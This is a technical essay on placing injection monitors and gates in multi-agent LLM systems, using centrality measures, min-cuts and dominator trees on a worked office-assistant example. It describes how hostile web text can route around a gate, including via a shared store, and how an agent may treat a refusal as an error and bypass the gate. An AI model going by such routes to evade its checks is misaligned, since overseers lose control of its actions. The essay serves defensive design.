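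*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) more directly tests where to put checks. It ranks the channels between agents by how much harm corrupted messages on them would do. The score combines eight features. Six come from the graph, including a version of betweenness for links, and two come from trial runs that remove a channel or replace its messages with filler and measure how much accuracy drops. The researchers included the trial runs because a channel can lie on many paths and still carry information that the receiver also gets from elsewhere.

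Their score rates a channel as riskier if many shortest paths use it. Unlike a simple search for hubs, it also lowers the rating if the agents at the channel's ends have many other connections, because those agents have more chances to compare what they hear. In customer-service tasks, the top 10% of channels covered 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for channels chosen at random. With detectors on a fifth of the channels, the ranking prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% for random placement. That is a useful gain when detectors are limited, although about two thirds of the attacks still succeeded. These figures are for the combined score, so they don't show how well betweenness would do alone.

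Other evidence also suggests that the shape of the graph leaves a lot unexplained. *ValueFlow* (2026) measured how a change in one agent's values spreads through a system. Its formula predicted the effect on the final outputs from how easily the agents are swayed, how many of the output agents the changed agent can reach, and how many agents feed into the changed agent, but it left about 88% of the variation unexplained. The formula doesn't include betweenness, so this isn't a direct test, but a score based only on the graph's arrows has the same basic weakness because it doesn't account for what a model will do with a message it receives.

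In their threat list for multi-agent systems, Nguyen and colleagues propose looking for high-betweenness agents in interaction graphs to find bottlenecks where escalated decisions pile up. They label the idea hypothetical. Betweenness is a reasonable score for that purpose, but the proposal is not evidence that such agents make good gates.

### When centrality works in control networks

Engineers who work on power grids and similar systems have studied when centrality is a good guide to where to place monitors. In their models, each node is a piece of equipment with a numerical state that rises or falls depending on the states of its neighbours. An attacker feeds false data into some nodes, trying to disturb the network as much as possible without pushing any monitored reading over its alarm threshold. The defender places monitors to minimise the damage from the worst such attack.

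Nguyen, Hertzberg and Teixeira (2024), in *Centrality-based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems*, put one monitor on the most central node and compared the result with the best possible placement. They used random networks of 10 to 20 nodes in which the attacker controlled one or two. Betweenness worked better as a measure of centrality than the number of neighbours or the average distance to other nodes. The worst attack typically did less than 15% more damage than under the best placement, and choosing the node took about 90% less time than finding the best placement. On a standard model of a power grid with 14 connection points, the most central point was number 4 and the best was number 2, but the difference in damage was under 2%.

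These are good results for a shortcut, but all the tests used a single monitor. For larger budgets, the method adds up the monitors' individual scores, which ignores overlap like that between the orchestrator and the research agent.

In later work, Nguyen, Anand and Teixeira (2026), in *Katz Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Positive Networks*, wrote that betweenness and the other two measures aren't directly applicable to security, because they ignore how the network's state changes over time. They turned to Katz centrality, which adds up influence along walks of every length:

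*K* = Σ<sub>*i*≥1</sub> (*D*<sup>−1</sup>*A*)<sup>*i*</sup>

The matrix *A* holds the strength of each link, and *D* holds each node's total incoming strength plus a damping term that pulls its state back towards zero. The *i*-th term in the sum is the influence that travels along walks of exactly *i* steps. The paper uses two versions of *K*: one accounts for the alarm thresholds and describes how visible an attack is at each monitor, while the other accounts for how much each node matters and describes how much harm the attack does.

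With these two matrices, the engineers can calculate the worst-case damage exactly, by solving a problem whose size depends on the number of monitors and attacked nodes and stays the same however large the network is. The proof needs several conditions:

- The states change linearly, and neither the states nor the attack signals ever become negative.
- Every node can reach every other node, a property called strong connectivity.
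- The network is already fairly robust. Even with no monitors at all, the damage must stay below a limit that depends on the alarm thresholds and on how much each node matters.

If the attacker's energy has no limit, there must also be at least as many monitors as attacked nodes, and their readings must give independent information about the attack. Otherwise the attacker can do unlimited damage without setting off an alarm.

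The paper's procedure for choosing monitors scores nodes by how clearly each would register the most damaging attacks, picks the highest-scoring nodes, and adds more until the monitors can cover every attack under consideration. It is not guaranteed to find the best set. In tests on 200 random networks with 20 or 30 nodes, its median result was close to that of the best set within the budget, though it typically used one more monitor than the budget allowed.

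The office assistant doesn't meet the connectivity condition, because no arrow leads into W or out of E. A fuller drawing might meet it, since real tools send results back and real web requests send data out. Linearity is a much bigger problem. In a linear system, halving the input halves the effect. A language model may ignore a hostile instruction on ten web pages and follow it on the eleventh because of a small change in wording. Nobody has shown how to assign the links between agents fixed strengths that would predict this behavior.

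The alarms also work differently. A monitor in these models adds up the size of a signal over time and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold, so one email with a false invoice may do all its harm before the alarm goes off. Even in a system that met every condition, the theorem would only limit how much damage an undetected attack can do. A power company may tolerate 15% more disturbance than the best placement would allow, but a gate in front of the email service has to allow or block each email.

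## What if messages do not take the shortest route?

Ordinary betweenness counts only shortest paths, but messages in the office assistant don't have to take the route with the fewest steps. To predict how much traffic will pass through a monitor, a team needs a measure that matches how messages move in its system.

### How often real traffic takes the shortest route

The internet is a useful comparison because people have measured its routes. *Describing and Simulating Internet Routes* (Leguay, Latapy and colleagues, 2004) compared the routes in one data set with the shortest paths between the same endpoints. Only 19.34% of the routes were shortest paths. Routes averaged 15.57 hops, compared with 12.55 for the shortest paths. A typical route did not pass through the best-connected nodes. *Weighted Shortest Path Models* (2014) found a wider gap in two other data sets, where routes averaged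 14.11 and 14.57 hops and shortest paths averaged 6.36 and 7.39.

*Exploring networks with traceroute-like probes* attributes the detours to commercial agreements, congestion and the policies of network administrators, though it still treats the shortest path as a reasonable first approximation. *Incremental deployment of network monitors based on Group Betweenness Centrality* points out that betweenness predicts the load on each node well when a network's routers follow shortest paths. In an agent system, a language model chooses the next step instead of a router, and there is no particular reason to expect it to follow the shortest path.

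People who search a network without a map may be a closer comparison. *Analysis of network flows in complex networks* (Bockholt, 2021) describes a study of more than 50,000 attempts at a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another. On average, players took one more step than they needed. In the office assistant, the route through the orchestrator and the route that avoids it differ by only one step.

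### What moves, and how it spreads

Borgatti (2005), in *Centrality and network flow*, classified the things that flow through networks by the routes they follow and the way they spread. He distinguished four kinds of route:

- A shortest path has the fewest possible steps.
- A path may be longer, but it never visits the same node twice.
- A trail may return to a node, but it never uses the same link twice.
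- A walk may repeat both nodes and links.

Something can also spread by transfer, serial replication or broadcast. A transferred item, such as a parcel, is only ever in one place. In serial replication, as with gossip, one person tells one friend at a time and still knows it. A broadcast sends a copy to every neighbour at once.

That makes twelve combinations. Bockholt reprints Borgatti's table of which standard measures suit each one, and betweenness appears only under transfer along shortest paths. Betweenness splits each pair's point among that pair's shortest paths, which makes sense only if whatever moves takes just one of them. Seven of the combinations have no standard measure.

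Agent traffic falls into several of these combinations, and one system can contain all of them.

| Agent traffic | How it spreads | Route | What to calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegated task | Transfer | Usually a path, rarely chosen for its length | Routing betweenness, explained below |
| A document in a shared store | One copy per reader | Path or trail | No standard measure, so trace or simulate the copies |
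| A broadcast message | Copies to all neighbours at once | Every available route | Number of neighbours for immediate exposure, closeness for arrival time |
| A retry loop | Transfer | Walk | Expected number of visits to each component |

Closeness measures how few steps separate a node from the others. It suits a broadcast because copies travel along every route, so the first copy to arrive has taken a shortest route. Ordinary betweenness would be enough for delegated tasks only if they took shortest paths.

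Copying also means that a gate at a high-scoring location may not stop an attack. Suppose the research agent always reports a web page to the orchestrator and also saves it to the store. A monitor at the orchestrator then sees 100% of the hostile pages. A gate there can refuse the copy it receives, but the other copy still reaches the email service through the store, the coding agent and the tool proxy, so the gate may not prevent any false invoices.

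Borgatti simulated different kinds of flow to see how much a mismatch between measure and flow matters, recording how soon and how often each node received traffic. The standard formulas were fully applicable only to the flows they were designed for and gave what he called the "wrong" answer on others. He concluded that the most common measures are unsuitable for most of the flows researchers usually care about.

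Bockholt found milder effects when she recalculated betweenness from the routes that travellers had actually used, based on records that included US airline trips, journeys on London's transport network and the Wikipedia game. The overall rankings changed surprisingly little, but a few nodes were far more or less important than their standard scores indicated. A few large errors are tolerable in a description of a whole transport network, but a team that is about to put its only gate on one component needs to know whether that component's score is badly wrong.

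### Flow betweenness

Freeman, Borgatti and White (1991), in *Centrality in valued graphs*, proposed a measure that counts longer routes as well. It treats each link as a pipe with a fixed capacity. For two points *j* and *k*, let *m*<sub>*jk*</sub> be the most that all the pipes together can carry from *j* to *k*, and let *m*<sub>*jk*</sub>(*i*) be the part of that flow that passes through *i*. The flow betweenness of *i* is

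*C*<sub>F</sub>(*i*) = Σ<sub>*j*<*k*</sub> *m*<sub>*jk*</sub>(*i*)

where the sum leaves out pairs that include *i* itself. Dividing by the total flow between the same pairs gives a score from 0 to 1. In the paper's example of five points, the pairs that don't include point *b* can exchange 20 units in all, and 5 of those units have to go through *b*, so *b* scores 0.25. On a graph without cycles, where only one path joins any two points, and with every capacity set to 1, the measure gives the same result as ordinary betweenness.

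The definition is ambiguous because a network can often carry its maximum flow in more than one way. In their worked example, Freeman and colleagues count only the flow that a point has to carry. *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks* (Newman, 2005) describes their rule as the largest flow the point could carry in any solution. The two rules give very different scores in the office assistant. If every arrow has a capacity of one unit, the maximum flow from W to E is one unit, since only one arrow leaves W. Under the first rule, the research agent and the tool proxy score 1 because they have to carry that unit, while the orchestrator, store and coding agent score 0. Under the second, all five score 1. The first rule is much more useful for placing a gate, so it's worth checking which one a software package uses.

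The measure needs a capacity for every link, and it describes a network carrying as much as it can. Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues recommend it in *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) for cases where actors may take a longer route because somebody has blocked the shortest one. Newman objects that a maximum flow still requires traffic to follow an ideal set of routes, and usually nothing directs information along those routes. The measure fits prompt injection even less well, because an injection can be a single hidden sentence, which uses almost no capacity.

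### Random-walk betweenness

Newman's own measure is at the opposite extreme from shortest paths. Each node has no information about where the target is, so it passes the message to a randomly chosen neighbour, and this repeats until the message arrives. A node's score is the net number of times the message passes through it, averaged over all pairs of start and target.

Newman's measure counts only net movement. If a message followed arrows at random from W through the office assistant, it would visit the calendar agent on 27% of its trips to E. Each time it would go straight back to the orchestrator, because the calendar agent can send messages only there. The movements there and back cancel, so a dead end like the calendar agent scores nothing for these visits.

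The calculation uses an electrical circuit. Replace every link with an identical resistor, feed one unit of current in at *s* and take it out at *t*. If *V*<sub>*i*</sub> is the voltage at node *i*, and *A*<sub>*ij*</sub> is 1 when *i* and *j* share a link and 0 otherwise, the current through *i* is

*I*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>(*st*)</sup> = ½ Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *A*<sub>*ij*</sub> |*V*<sub>*i*</sub> − *V*<sub>*j*</sub>|

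for any *i* other than *s* and *t*, which each carry exactly one unit. The score averages this over all pairs:

*b*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*s*<*t*</sub> *I*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>(*st*)</sup> / (½*n*(*n* − 1))

Newman proves that this current equals the net flow of random walks.

Newman illustrates the benefit with two groups of five people, each of whom knows everyone in their own group. A, in one group, knows B, in the other. C belongs to neither group but knows both A and B. Every shortest path between the groups uses the direct link from A to B, so C scores 0.200, the same as an ordinary group member. That score comes entirely from paths that start or end at C, which Newman includes in the count. Yet gossip could easily get from A to B through C. Random-walk betweenness gives C 0.333, compared with 0.269 for ordinary members and 0.670 for A and B. Flow betweenness also underrates C in another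 example, where three contacts join the two groups. The connections through A and B are enough to carry the maximum flow, so C scores only 0.004.

The coding agent is in a similar position to C, because it lies on no shortest path from the web to the email service. Newman's formula requires two-way links, so this calculation assumes that every arrow in the office assistant works in both directions. When one unit of current enters at W and leaves at E, 7/11 flows from the research agent to the orchestrator and 4/11 flows through the store to the coding agent. The orchestrator passes 1/11 to the coding agent and 6/11 to the tool proxy. The coding agent therefore carries 5/11, or about 45%. The two-way assumption causes no problem for this pair, because none of the current runs against an arrow in the original drawing.

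Calculating random-walk betweenness on a graph with *n* nodes and *m* links takes time proportional to (*m* + *n*)*n*², which is about the same as flow betweenness and slower than ordinary betweenness. Newman found it practical for networks of up to about 10,000 nodes on the desktop computers of the time, and Abeltino and colleagues still name the amount of computation as its main limitation. That hardly matters for an agent system with 17 components. The assumption that messages move at random is a bigger drawback, because an orchestrator chooses an agent to suit the task. Random-walk betweenness is a fair guess for a system that hasn't run yet, but a team can do better by using logs once they exist.

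### Routing betweenness, worked from logs

Dolev, Elovici and Puzis (2010), in *Routing Betweenness Centrality*, let the user supply the routing rule. Their measure accepts any rule that never sends a message round in a loop, and it includes shortest-path betweenness and flow betweenness as special cases. Shvydun (2025), in *Zoo of Centralities*, gives the formula as

*c*<sub>RBC</sub>(*i*) = Σ<sub>*j*,*k*</sub> δ<sub>*j*,*k*</sub>(*i*) *T*(*j*,*k*)

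Here δ<sub>*j*,*k*</sub>(*i*) is the probability that a message from *j* to *k* passes through *i*, and *T*(*j*,*k*) is the number of messages that *j* sends to *k*. Setting *T* to 1 for the pair W and E, and to 0 for every other pair, leaves only the traffic relevant to the gate.

Suppose the logs show where text from the web goes on its way to becoming an email. The research agent sends 40% of it to the orchestrator and 60% to the store. The orchestrator sends 70% of what it receives to the tool proxy and 30% to the coding agent. Everything in the store goes to the coding agent, and everything from the coding agent goes to the tool proxy. To find a component's share, take the share of each component that feeds it, multiply by the fraction sent along that arrow, and add up the results:

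- Orchestrator: 0.4
- Store: 0.6
- Coding agent: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72
- Tool proxy: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.72 = 1

The coding agent sees almost three quarters of this traffic, although its share on shortest paths is zero. The orchestrator sees well under half.

Now suppose somebody rewrites the research agent's prompt so that it usually reports directly, sending 80% of its messages to the orchestrator and 20% to the store. The orchestrator's share doubles to 80%, and the coding agent's falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%. The table compares these results with the earlier measures for the same pair, W and E.

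| Component | Shortest path | Random walk | Logged routing | After the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, research agent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| O, orchestrator | 100% | 64% | 40% | 80% |
| C, coding agent | 0% | 45% | 72% | 44% |
| D, shared store | 0% | 36% | 60% | 20% |
| T, tool proxy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ranking of the three middle components depends on how much of its work the research agent sends to the orchestrator, and one sentence in a prompt can change that share. The orchestrator overtakes the store when the share reaches 50% and overtakes the coding agent at about 59%. The research agent and the tool proxy stay at 100% whatever the share.

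Shortest-path scores can change even more abruptly. *Axiomatic Analysis of Medial Centrality Measures* (2021) notes that one new link may completely change a graph's shortest paths. If the office let the research agent call the tool proxy directly, the shortest route would become W-R-T-E, and the orchestrator's share of shortest paths would drop from 100% to zero. If the research agent sent 5% of its web text over this new link and divided the rest as in the original logs, the orchestrator's share under routing betweenness would fall only from 40% to 38%, which much better reflects the change in what a monitor there would record.

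Dolev, Elovici and Puzis also score groups of monitors and allow for monitors that inspect only a sample. With the original logged shares, monitors at the orchestrator and the store would together inspect all the traffic, because each item passes through one or the other. Only 12% of the traffic could be checked at the orchestrator and then again at the coding agent. A monitor that samples one message in ten would inspect 4% of the traffic if placed at the orchestrator and 10% if placed at the tool proxy.

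When the routing rule depends on both the source and the target of a message, scoring every node takes time proportional to *n*²*m*. If the rule depends only on the target, the time falls by a factor of *n*. In an agent system, the next step also depends on the message's content, so a team may need separate shares for different kinds of task.

Retries break the no-loop condition. Suppose the coding agent returns 20% of its work to the orchestrator, which may send some of it back again. Let *o* and *c* be the average number of visits to the orchestrator and the coding agent per item, with the other shares as in the original logs. Then

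*o* = 0.4 + 0.2*c*  and  *c* = 0.6 + 0.3*o*

which gives about 0.55 visits to the orchestrator and 0.77 to the coding agent. But only 52% of items reach the orchestrator at all, and 72% reach the coding agent, because some visit more than once. The number of visits tells a team how much work a monitor will have to do. For coverage, it needs the share of items that pass through at least once.

### Why the shares are hard to estimate

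A share estimated by counting log entries can be imprecise. If the research agent passed on 100 items and 40 went to the orchestrator, the estimate is 40%, but because of chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 50%. That range includes the point at which the orchestrator and the store change places.

The share of items that an agent forwards to each recipient can also depend on where the items came from. Suppose the orchestrator forwarded 1,000 items last month, 800 from the calendar agent and 200 from the research agent. It sent 700 to the tool proxy and the other 300 to the coding agent, so the proxy's overall share is 70%. But if 680 of those 700 came from the calendar agent, the proxy received only 20 of the research agent's 200 items, or 10%, and the coding agent received the other 90%. Using that 90% instead of the overall 30% raises the coding agent's estimated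 share of web traffic from 72% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) to 96% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9).

Bockholt explains that when analysts combine many journeys into one graph, the graph no longer shows that a traveller's next step may depend on the previous one. One remedy is to treat "at the orchestrator, having come from the research agent" as a separate state, and to estimate shares for each state. This takes more data, since each state has fewer examples, and it isn't always clear how many previous steps to include.

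Logs also have gaps. Onnela and Christakis (2011), in *Spreading paths in partially observed social networks*, tested how gaps affect estimates of the routes taken by whatever is spreading. They simulated infections on 80 networks built from mobile phone calls, so they knew each infection's actual path, and then hid some of the people and links. When they hid 20% of the people, along with their links, and then another 20% of the original links, 44% of the links remained. The shortest visible paths were on average 50% longer than the real shortest paths. They were only 32% longer than the paths the infections actually took, because the infections hadn't taken the shortest paths.

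These two errors have opposite effects on the apparent path length. In 35 of the 80 networks, the visible paths were on average shorter than the actual ones. Because the errors can cancel out, an analyst who checks only the length of a reconstructed route could get the right number of steps even if the message took a different route.

Even a complete log can be out of date if the system has changed since. An internet router usually looks up where to send each packet in a table, whereas an agent's model chooses the route during the run. Its choice can depend on the wording of the task, earlier results in its context, and whether a tool has just failed. If the email tool returns an error, the orchestrator may hand the job to the coding agent, so the shares during an outage can differ considerably from those in a normal week. A new model version may also choose differently with the same prompts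 and tools. It therefore makes sense to calculate the shares separately for each version, keep failed runs in the sample, and report a range of plausible shares, which reflects the uncertainty better than one figure.

### When a gate changes the route

The logs show the shares from before the gate existed, and the agents may behave differently once it starts refusing items. Suppose a team sees that 80% of web text passes through the orchestrator after the new prompt, puts a gate there, and expects it to miss the other 20%. The gate refuses an item and returns the refusal to the research agent, which still has a task to finish. The agent may treat the refusal as an ordinary error and leave the material in the store for the coding agent.

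If *p* is the share of hostile items that first go to the gate, and *r* is the probability that a refused item gets through by another route, then even a gate that refuses every hostile item will miss a share of

(1 − *p*) + *pr*

With *p* at 0.8 and *r* at 0.5, the gate misses 60% of the hostile items, three times the rate estimated from the logs. An agent that keeps trying to finish its work can cause this without anyone intending harm.

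Traffic can also create routes that weren't in the graph. In Bockholt's example, an airline adds a direct flight because many passengers have been making the same connection. OpenAI's agents did something comparable when they replaced their lost message board within days.

An attacker can choose the route from the start. The hidden text on a web page might include an instruction for the research agent to save the supplier's bank details in the shared notes. If the agent complies, those details go to the store, even if 99% of ordinary pages go to the orchestrator. For the attacker's text, *p* is then close to zero, and counting ordinary traffic would not have revealed this.

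Even without an attacker, a clean record doesn't prove that a route is never used. Suppose 1,000 tasks have run and none of them used the store to reach the email service. If the true rate were 3 in 1,000, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of 1,000 independent tasks would use this route, because 0.997<sup>1000</sup> is about 0.05. An office that runs 1,000 tasks a day could therefore average about three a day that bypass its gate and still see none on the day it checks. This calculation can't be used to bound how often an attack would use the route, because an attacker's tasks aren't a random sample of ordinary ones.

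Unlike the orchestrator's 80%, the tool proxy's 100% comes from the arrows in the drawing. Every route from W to E passes through T, so the figure stays at 100% however the agents divide their work. Any guarantee that holds for all routings has to come from the arrows in this way, and it lasts only until an agent gains a new arrow.

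## Which set of gates leaves no unguarded route?

A set of gates leaves no unguarded route from the sources to the sinks if the gated components form a cut. You can test this by deleting those components from the drawing and following the remaining arrows from each source. Any path that reaches a sink is a bypass. The result depends only on which arrows exist, so it holds for every routing.

In the office assistant, the research agent {R} and the tool proxy {T} are each a cut on their own. The orchestrator {O} is not, because the route through the shared store bypasses it. Adding a gate at the shared store (D) or the coding agent (C) gives the cuts {O, D} and {O, C}. Every other cut is one of these four plus unnecessary gates. The web (W) and the email service (E) aren't candidates because the office doesn't control them.

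### The smallest number of gates

Two routes that share no component except their ends need two gates, because a single gate can sit on only one of them. In the same way, *k* such routes need at least *k* gates. Karl Menger proved in 1927 that there is always a set of gates as small as this reasoning allows. For a source *s* and a sink *t* with no direct arrow from *s* to *t*,

smallest number of components that cut every route from *s* to *t* = largest number of routes from *s* to *t* that share no other component.

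Menger's theorem makes an answer easy to check. You can show that one gate isn't enough by listing two separate routes, and that two gates are enough by finding a cut with two components. In the office assistant, the only arrow from W leads to the research agent, so every route passes through that agent and one gate is enough.

### The cheapest set of gates

Some gates are more burdensome than others, so the least burdensome cut may not be the one with the fewest gates. We can find it using the max-flow/min-cut theorem, which Ford and Fulkerson published in 1956. If every arrow has a capacity, the maximum flow from source to sink equals the smallest total capacity of any set of arrows whose removal leaves no route between them.

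The theorem is about arrows, whereas a team wants to put gates on components. Splitting each component in two solves this:

1. Replace each component *v* with an entrance *v*<sub>in</sub> and an exit *v*<sub>out</sub>, and join them with one arrow whose capacity is the cost of a gate at *v*.
2. Redraw each original arrow from *u* to *v* so that it runs from *u*<sub>out</sub> to *v*<sub>in</sub>, and give it unlimited capacity.
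3. If there are several sources, add an artificial start with an unlimited arrow to each of them. Do the same at the other end for several sinks.

A cut with a finite total can then contain only arrows inside components, and its total is the cost of the gates. The "flow" is used only for this calculation and doesn't represent how many messages the agents send.

Suppose a gate would take 9 days of work at the research agent, 4 at the orchestrator, 1 at the store, 3 at the coding agent and 6 at the tool proxy. Ford and Fulkerson's method treats these numbers as capacities and fills routes that have capacity to spare. The route W-R-O-T-E can carry 4 units before the orchestrator is full, and W-R-D-C-T-E can carry 1 before the store is full. Nothing more can then get through, so the maximum flow is 5. The minimum cut is {O, D}, which also takes 5 days. These two gates take one day less than a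 single gate at the tool proxy. If an off-the-shelf gateway reduced the work at the proxy to 4 days, {T} would become the minimum cut.

Control engineers use minimum cuts for a related purpose. In *Actuator Security Indices Based on Perfect Undetectability*, Milošević, Teixeira and colleagues (2018) rate each actuator in a system such as a power grid by how many sensors and actuators an attacker must control to misuse it without leaving any trace in the sensor readings. The exact number is NP-hard to calculate, and a small change in the system can change it drastically. In one of their examples, nobody can misuse a particular actuator unnoticed until the strength of one link drops from 0.01 to zero, after which an attacker needs to control only that actuator. They therefore propose an upper bound based on minimum cuts, which is quick to calculate and depends only on which links the engineers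 include in the model. The links between agents change strength with every new prompt, so a measure that ignores strength is appealing for agent systems too.

### Dominator trees

A team that wants only single chokepoints can use dominators. A component dominates E if every route from W to E passes through it. The dominator tree has W at the top and every other component directly below its nearest dominator. In the office assistant, R sits below W, and O, D, C and T sit below R. The calendar agent K sits below O, and E sits below T.

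A component's single chokepoints are the components above it in the tree. These are T and R for E, and O and R for K, so the orchestrator would be a good place for a gate that protects the calendar from web text. One tree shows these chokepoints for every possible sink, and standard algorithms build it in time roughly proportional to the number of arrows. But the tree shows only single components, so it leaves out pairs such as {O, D}.

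### A second source and a second way out

Suppose the office connects a mailbox M to the calendar agent so that the assistant can read meeting requests. Anyone can send mail to that address, so M is a second source. Its shortest route to the email service, M-K-O-T-E, doesn't pass through the research agent, so {R} is no longer a cut. The route W-R-D-C-T-E shares only the tool proxy T with that route, so {T} is the only single-node cut. In a dominator tree drawn from an artificial start above W and M, only T lies between the start and E.

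Suppose somebody also gives the coding agent its own email credential, which adds an arrow from C to E. The routes W-R-D-C-E and M-K-O-T-E share only E, so one gate is no longer enough. Two gates are enough, and the smallest sets are {T, C}, {R, K}, {R, O}, {O, C} and {O, D}. The gate at the tool proxy, which covered every route before the change, still works as designed, but email the coding agent sends with its own credential bypasses it.

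*AuthorityLens* (2026) found the same effect in the settings of real coding agents. It works out which outcomes a configuration allows and which parties would have to act together to produce each one. OpenCode's Plan setting blocks the agent's built-in file editing but still lets it use a command shell and delegate. Those are other routes to the same results, so the setting changed neither of the paper's measures. Gemini's Plan setting removes shell access, which closed every route that depended on the shell and cut the number of achievable outcomes from 552 to 76.

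### Different rules for different pairs

So far one rule has applied to every source and every sink, but real policies often apply only to particular pairs. An office may require a check before web text can trigger an email and before customers' mail can enter the shared store. Finding the smallest set of arrows that separates the source from the sink in each such pair is called the directed multicut problem.

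Handling the rules one at a time can use more gates than necessary. In the version with the mailbox but without the coding agent's credential, a team might put a gate at T for the first rule and another at K for the second. But one gate at R could apply both rules. Every route from the web to the email service passes through R, and so does every route from the mailbox to the store, because only R can write there.

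*Directed Multicut with linearly ordered terminals* (Erbacher, Jaeger and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which handling the points one at a time cuts more arrows than necessary. Nothing may flow from the first of three points to the other two, or from the second to the third. The smallest cut for the first point takes three arrows, and separating the second from the third then takes two more. A different set of four arrows blocks all the forbidden flows.

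With one source and one sink, Ford and Fulkerson's method quickly finds the smallest set of gates. With two or more source-sink pairs, the problem is NP-hard, even if the second pair is the first reversed. An office faces that case if it wants to keep web text away from its private records and those records off the web. Fast approximations exist, but the best one that Erbacher and colleagues knew of guarantees only a set within a factor of nearly √*n* of the smallest, where *n* is the number of nodes.

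As with monitor placement, this difficulty matters only for large graphs. A laptop can test all 131,072 possible sets of gates in a graph with 17 components.

A multicut calculation finds only where the gates can go. If the assistant may answer customers' mail but may not send emails prompted by a web page, the gate at T still needs information about which of the two prompted each email.

### Components that cannot host a gate

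Some components can report what passes through them but can't hold it. The calculation gives these components an unlimited gate cost, so the lowest-cost cut avoids them where possible. If the tool proxy in the version with the mailbox could only report, the remaining choices would be the two-gate sets {R, K}, {R, O}, {O, C} and {O, D}. If the research agent and the orchestrator couldn't host gates either, the route W-R-O-T-E would have no place for one. The calculation would return an unlimited cost, and the team would have to change the system, for example by replacing the proxy.

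Programmers can also use penalties to express preferences about where checks go. For example, a programmer who prefers security checks in a class that already handles cryptography over one that formats text can assign a high penalty to checks in the text-formatting class.

A cut that works in theory can still be hard to implement. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models how a hidden fault in an agent could lead to destruction across a whole fleet, and lists every minimal set of conditions whose removal would prevent it. A reliable authorisation gate outside the agents is enough by itself, because every path needs permission for the harmful action. Separately protected offline recovery is also enough, although it limits the damage rather than preventing the first deletion. A team that can't guarantee any such measure has to combine several. One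 combination isolates the channels that could trigger the fault and stops it from spreading between agents. Another combines checks on software releases, control over writes to lasting storage and limits on replication, and it leaves a path open if any of the three fails.

### Gates that miss some attacks

A cut guarantees that every attack meets a gate, but real gates miss some attacks. Suppose the gates fail independently, and the gate at component *v* misses a share *m*<sub>*v*</sub> of the attacks that reach it. The share of attacks that get through a whole route is then the product of the miss rates of the gates on it. The weakest route is the one with the largest product.

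Multiplying along every route would take too long in a large graph, but logarithms turn the product into a sum:

−ln(*m*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>2</sub> × … × *m*<sub>*k*</sub>) = (−ln *m*<sub>1</sub>) + (−ln *m*<sub>2</sub>) + … + (−ln *m*<sub>*k*</sub>)

If each component has a length of −ln *m*<sub>*v*</sub>, where *m*<sub>*v*</sub> is its miss rate, the route with the largest product of miss rates is the shortest one. A miss rate is never above 1, so no length is negative, and any standard shortest-path method will find this route. A component has length zero if it has no gate and infinite length if its gate is perfect.

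Suppose that in the office with both the mailbox and the coding agent's own credential, the gates miss 20% of attacks at R, 10% at O, 30% at C and 5% at T.

| Route | Gates on it | Attacks that get through | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-R-D-C-E | R, C | 6% | 2.81 |
| M-K-O-C-E | O, C | 3% | 3.51 |
| W-R-O-C-E | R, O, C | 0.6% | 5.12 |
| M-K-O-T-E | O, T | 0.5% | 5.30 |
| W-R-O-T-E | R, O, T | 0.1% | 6.91 |

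The weakest route is the one through the store. A better gate at the tool proxy wouldn't strengthen it, and halving the miss rate at the coding agent would lower the route's miss rate only to 3%. Revoking the coding agent's credential, which removes an arrow instead of improving a gate, would be much more effective. The weakest route would then be M-K-O-T-E, at 0.5%.

The 6% figure assumes that the gates at R and C fail independently, which is optimistic. If they use the same detector, a text that gets past one will probably get past the other, and up to 20% of attacks could get through. An attacker may also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 6% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 46%.

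A gate that requires approval can fail if the approvers wrongly allow an action. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) separates the graph of who can send messages to whom from the record of which groups may approve an action. It defines an "authority cut" as the smallest group whose approval is enough. If any two of three reviewers can release an email, the authority cut has two members, and an attacker has to win over two reviewers. If the orchestrator can also release the email alone, the authority cut shrinks to one member, even though the message graph stays the same.

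### From kernel hooks to networks of machines

Operating-system researchers faced the same placement problem long before AI agents existed. The Linux Security Modules framework keeps the access policy in a separate module, and programmers insert hooks, which are calls to that module, at many points in the kernel's code. In *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (2002), Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang wrote that checks inside the kernel are faster and more secure than intercepting each program's requests at the boundary. But it is harder to verify that checks inside the kernel cover every sensitive operation, so the researchers built tools that test the placement while the system runs. In *Automatic Placement of Authorization Hooks in the Linux Security Modules Framework* (2005), Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha used software to place the hooks.

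The same need arises in any server that manages resources for clients who don't trust one another. In *Leveraging “Choice” to Automate Authorization Hook Placement*, Muthukumaran, Jaeger and Ganapathy define the goal for such servers as complete mediation of all security-sensitive operations on shared resources.

King, Jha and colleagues (2010), in *Automating Security Mediation Placement*, treated placement as a graph-cut problem. Their tool reads a Java program whose programmer has labelled some inputs and outputs with security levels. It draws an arrow from one expression to another if the first can affect the value of the second, including indirectly, as when a secret decides which branch of the code runs. Any set of expressions that cuts every route the labels forbid is a valid set of places for checks. The tool offers several such sets, and the programmer picks one.

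The paper's example is logrotate, a program that moves old system logs into backup files. Information flows from its configuration file to the logs through the number of files to keep, the name of the file to move, and the new name. An attacker who controlled the name of the file to move could rotate away logs that hold evidence of an attack, and one who controlled the new name could overwrite another file. All three flows need a check, but there is some choice about where to put it. For instance, the check on the number of files can go where the program's loop starts or on the condition that ends it.

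The tool handled programs of 20,000 lines in under 100 seconds and reduced the number of places a programmer had to examine by about 90%. More than 80% of its choices resembled those of human programmers, though this figure covers only programs originally written in a language with security labels. Those programs are also easier to analyze than agent systems, because a compiler can follow how a value affects a branch in a program but not inside a language model.

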